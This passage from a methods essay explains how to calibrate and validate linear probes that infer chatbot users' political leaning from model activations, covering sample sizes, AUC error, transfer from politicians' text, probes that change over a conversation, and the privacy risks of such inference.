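The constant c moves the zero point, and the slope a sets how quickly confidence grows with the score. Both usually need changing. In the first section's invented example, the parties' average scores were 1.73 standard deviations apart in Congress and 0.35 apart among users. For a user whose score is one standard deviation above the midpoint between the parties, the congressional slope gives an 85 percent chance of being Republican, but the correct figure is 59 percent.

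The threshold can be off by more than that, since even neutral prompts scored on the Republican side of Tam's probe. Suppose the midpoint between Democratic and Republican users lies two standard deviations above the threshold. The probe then classifies nearly everyone as a Republican and is right 51 percent of the time. With labels for 25 users from each party, a researcher can estimate the midpoint with a standard error of 0.14 standard deviations. Moving the threshold to that estimate raises accuracy to about 57 percent, almost the best possible for this probe. Subtracting the users' average score from each user's score requires no labels, but it works only if the sample contains about as many Democrats as Republicans.

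Adjusting a and c can't correct a wrong direction. With a positive slope, the formula keeps users in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.60 in this example. If the probe ranked users at random, no threshold would help. The best weights for these users would give an AUC of 0.65, but 50 labeled users are far too few to estimate the 4,096 weights needed for a model like Llama 3.1 8B.

The right threshold may also differ between kinds of text. A threshold that works for short questions may be wrong for requests to edit a letter, so each common format needs its own calibration check.

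### How many users a test needs

A formula by Hanley and McNeil gives the approximate standard error of an AUC. For an AUC of A with n users on each side,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random Republicans both score above a random Democrat. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random Republican scores above two random Democrats. For A = 0.60, Q₁ is 0.429 and Q₂ is 0.450. With 200 users from each party, the standard error is about 0.028.

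| Users per side | Standard error | 95% interval for an AUC of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.49–0.71 |
| 67 | 0.049 | 0.50–0.70 |
| 200 | 0.028 | 0.54–0.66 |
| 800 | 0.014 | 0.57–0.63 |

A sample of 400 people is therefore enough to show that the probe does better than guessing, but not to measure its AUC precisely. Splitting them into three engagement levels leaves about 67 people per side in each, and the interval then extends almost down to 0.50. Collecting more messages from each person makes that person's score more reliable but does not increase the number of people, so treating 50 messages from each of 400 users as 20,000 separate cases would make the interval far too narrow.

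The most informative comparison is with a second probe trained on other users from the same population, at the same layer of the same model. If both probes have an AUC of about 0.60, the users are hard to tell apart, and training on politicians has barely lowered the first probe's score. If the second probe reaches 0.75, the activations contain information that the first doesn't use. Smaller gaps are hard to detect. If each AUC has a standard error of about 0.028 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also about 0.028, so a gap of 0.05 is less than two standard errors. Equal scores are inconclusive if the second probe had too few users to learn from.

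### When to give no answer

A probe returns a number for every text, so the researcher has to decide when to ignore that number. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, GPT-4o's F1 score was around 0.5 where it reported the lowest confidence and above 0.8 where it reported the highest. With a calibrated probe, the researcher can similarly give no answer when the probability is close to 50 percent. But a recipe can also get a probability far from 50 percent because of its format, so this rule alone is unreliable on unfamiliar text.

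Filtering out non-political text first removes some of these cases. Volf and Simko built a dataset for training such filters. They define political text by its main topic and acknowledge that a text about politics may not favor either side. A question about how a bill becomes law would pass the filter without revealing its author's political leaning. Researchers should therefore report how many users the probe classified as well as how accurately it classified them, since a probe can achieve high accuracy by classifying only a few activists.

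### What people write to chatbots

Text with a clear political position is rare in chatbot conversations. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9 percent of them. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar share, 3.5 percent, for 42,300 conversations by American users in WildChat, one of the three collections.

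| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat | ShareChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the conversations became public | Users of a free service consented | Users of a model-comparison site accepted its terms | Users shared links |
| Conversations with political content | 3.3% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| Political conversations in which the user takes a position | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.8% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives 0.3 percent of all conversations in WildChat and 5.2 percent in ShareChat. A test on shared links would therefore contain far more opinions than ordinary use does. American users' political conversations also contained more opinions and stronger emotions after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election, so data from that week would make a probe look better than usual.

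Zu also had the models rate the positions users expressed. These ratings describe the text well enough for Zu's purpose, but they cannot serve as independent labels for a probe that reads the same text.

Of political messages, 64.7 percent ask for information. Another quarter ask for help with writing or processing a document, and the words in these messages may express someone else's opinion. A student who pastes in a Republican senator's speech for a summary could get a Republican score. People and models already make similar mistakes with other traits. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) describes a system that inferred five years of marketing experience from a prompt about a fictional cover letter. Scoring messages with and without the pasted text would show how much that text affects a probe's scores.

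### Directions that change during a conversation

A chatbot's earlier replies can even change what a direction indicates. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. To make the probes more robust, they included training examples in which a prompt told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth.

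Lampinen and colleagues then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. The probe still separated true and false answers to general science questions. On questions about the model's consciousness, however, it gave higher factuality scores to the answers the researchers counted as false than to the true ones. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. A science-fiction story on the same subject had a much weaker effect. The researchers interpret these results as the model adapting to a role.

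The experiments tested factual accuracy and ethics in only a few conversations, so they don't show that political directions reverse. The effect was also weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and barely present in the 4-billion one. Tam used Llama 3.1 8B, which is between those two in size but belongs to a different family. But the affected questions were about the subject under discussion. If political directions behave similarly, the scores would be least reliable when the user is talking about politics, for example after asking the model to argue like a conservative radio host.

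To test whether a chatbot's earlier replies affect the probe's score for a user's message, a researcher can add the same message to several conversations that differ only in those replies. Any change in the score then comes from the replies. Dividing that change by the difference between the average scores of Democratic and Republican users shows whether it is large enough to matter.

### Probes for other facts about users

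Probes for users' personal traits illustrate the danger of testing on artificial conversations. Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat write conversations in which the user had a certain age, gender, education or social class. They added the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another trait, and trained probes on the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B at that point. On held-out conversations from the same collection, the probes were 94 to 98 percent accurate.

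Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained ordinary text classifiers on the same conversations, using only short sequences of words and letters. They were 92 to 98 percent accurate, so the probes' results don't show that the model had inferred anything beyond what the wording makes plain. When Garg trained the classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama's, accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent, so part of what they had learned was how GPT-3.5 writes when simulating such users. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) also finds that simulated users carry recognizable traces of the data behind them.

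Chen and colleagues also tried the probes with 19 real people. After six turns, the probes were right about age, gender and education 78 percent of the time on average. But all 19 people had a college degree, 17 were between 18 and 34 years old, and 11 were women. Answering "adult, college-educated, woman" for everyone would have been right about 86 percent of the time, assuming that neither of the two people outside the 18-to-34 range was over 64. The probes were also less accurate for women than for men. Steering along related directions changed the model's answers as intended on at least 93 percent of test questions, so the model can use such information. But the test with 19 people doesn't show how well the model infers it from what real people write.

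Testing a political probe on scripted users would have the same problem. The script in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* has users state their view over three turns and then summarize it. Real users rarely do this. A probe that fails on these conversations will probably fail on real ones, but success shows only that it works when users state their views outright.

### Remedies for poor transfer

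Mixing several kinds of political text is the easiest remedy, because the labels already exist. Volf and Simko cut the largest of their datasets to 100,000 texts each to stop them from dominating. They also looked for texts that appeared in more than one dataset, since these would leak into the test data. A mixture should make a probe less dependent on the peculiarities of any one source, but the probe can't learn which opinions ordinary people tend to hold together unless some of the text comes from ordinary people.

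Labeling users by survey solves that problem but costs money. Paying the 400 people in the sample-size example $3 each would cost $1,200, but donating a chat history is a much bigger request than naming a Twitter account. A good training set would also need more than 400 people, and the final test would need separate users.

Domain adaptation combines a large set of politicians' texts with a small set from users. For a linear probe, the method that Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues used, called EasyAdapt, adds a correction for each group to the shared weights w:

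score for politicians = (w + u)·h
score for users = (w + v)·h

A penalty on large weights keeps the corrections u and v small unless the labels support larger ones. With a few hundred users, v can adjust the probe without relearning everything.

The choice of extra data matters more than its quantity. The much larger set of tweets by politicians' followers made Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues' word-cluster classifiers worse, but adding survey participants with more moderate views raised the AUC for conservatives and liberals from 0.662 to 0.690. A probe may likewise gain more from a second small survey than from another million congressional tweets.

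### Privacy

The GDPR lists political opinions among the special categories of personal data that require extra protection. Removing names and explicit self-descriptions from a chat history does not prevent someone from inferring such traits. After Zaman and Garimella filtered out messages in which users described their own demographics, their model still identified users' countries with an F1 score of 0.86 and their gender with a score of 0.76. They cite the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who argue that data protection law gives people rights over the data they provide but little protection against what others infer from it.

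*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* warns that campaigns could use inferred political alignment to target people who have never posted about politics. Wrong inferences can also do harm, because a system may treat someone according to views they don't hold. Five of the 19 people in Chen and colleagues' study were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them, even though politics was not among the inferred traits.

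A validation study should ask users to consent to having their politics inferred, not just to having their conversations used. Researchers can publish error rates for groups of users and delete the individual scores. Public collections such as WildChat are a poor substitute for donated conversation histories, because linking public conversations to voter records or survey answers would mean identifying users who agreed only to the release of their conversations.
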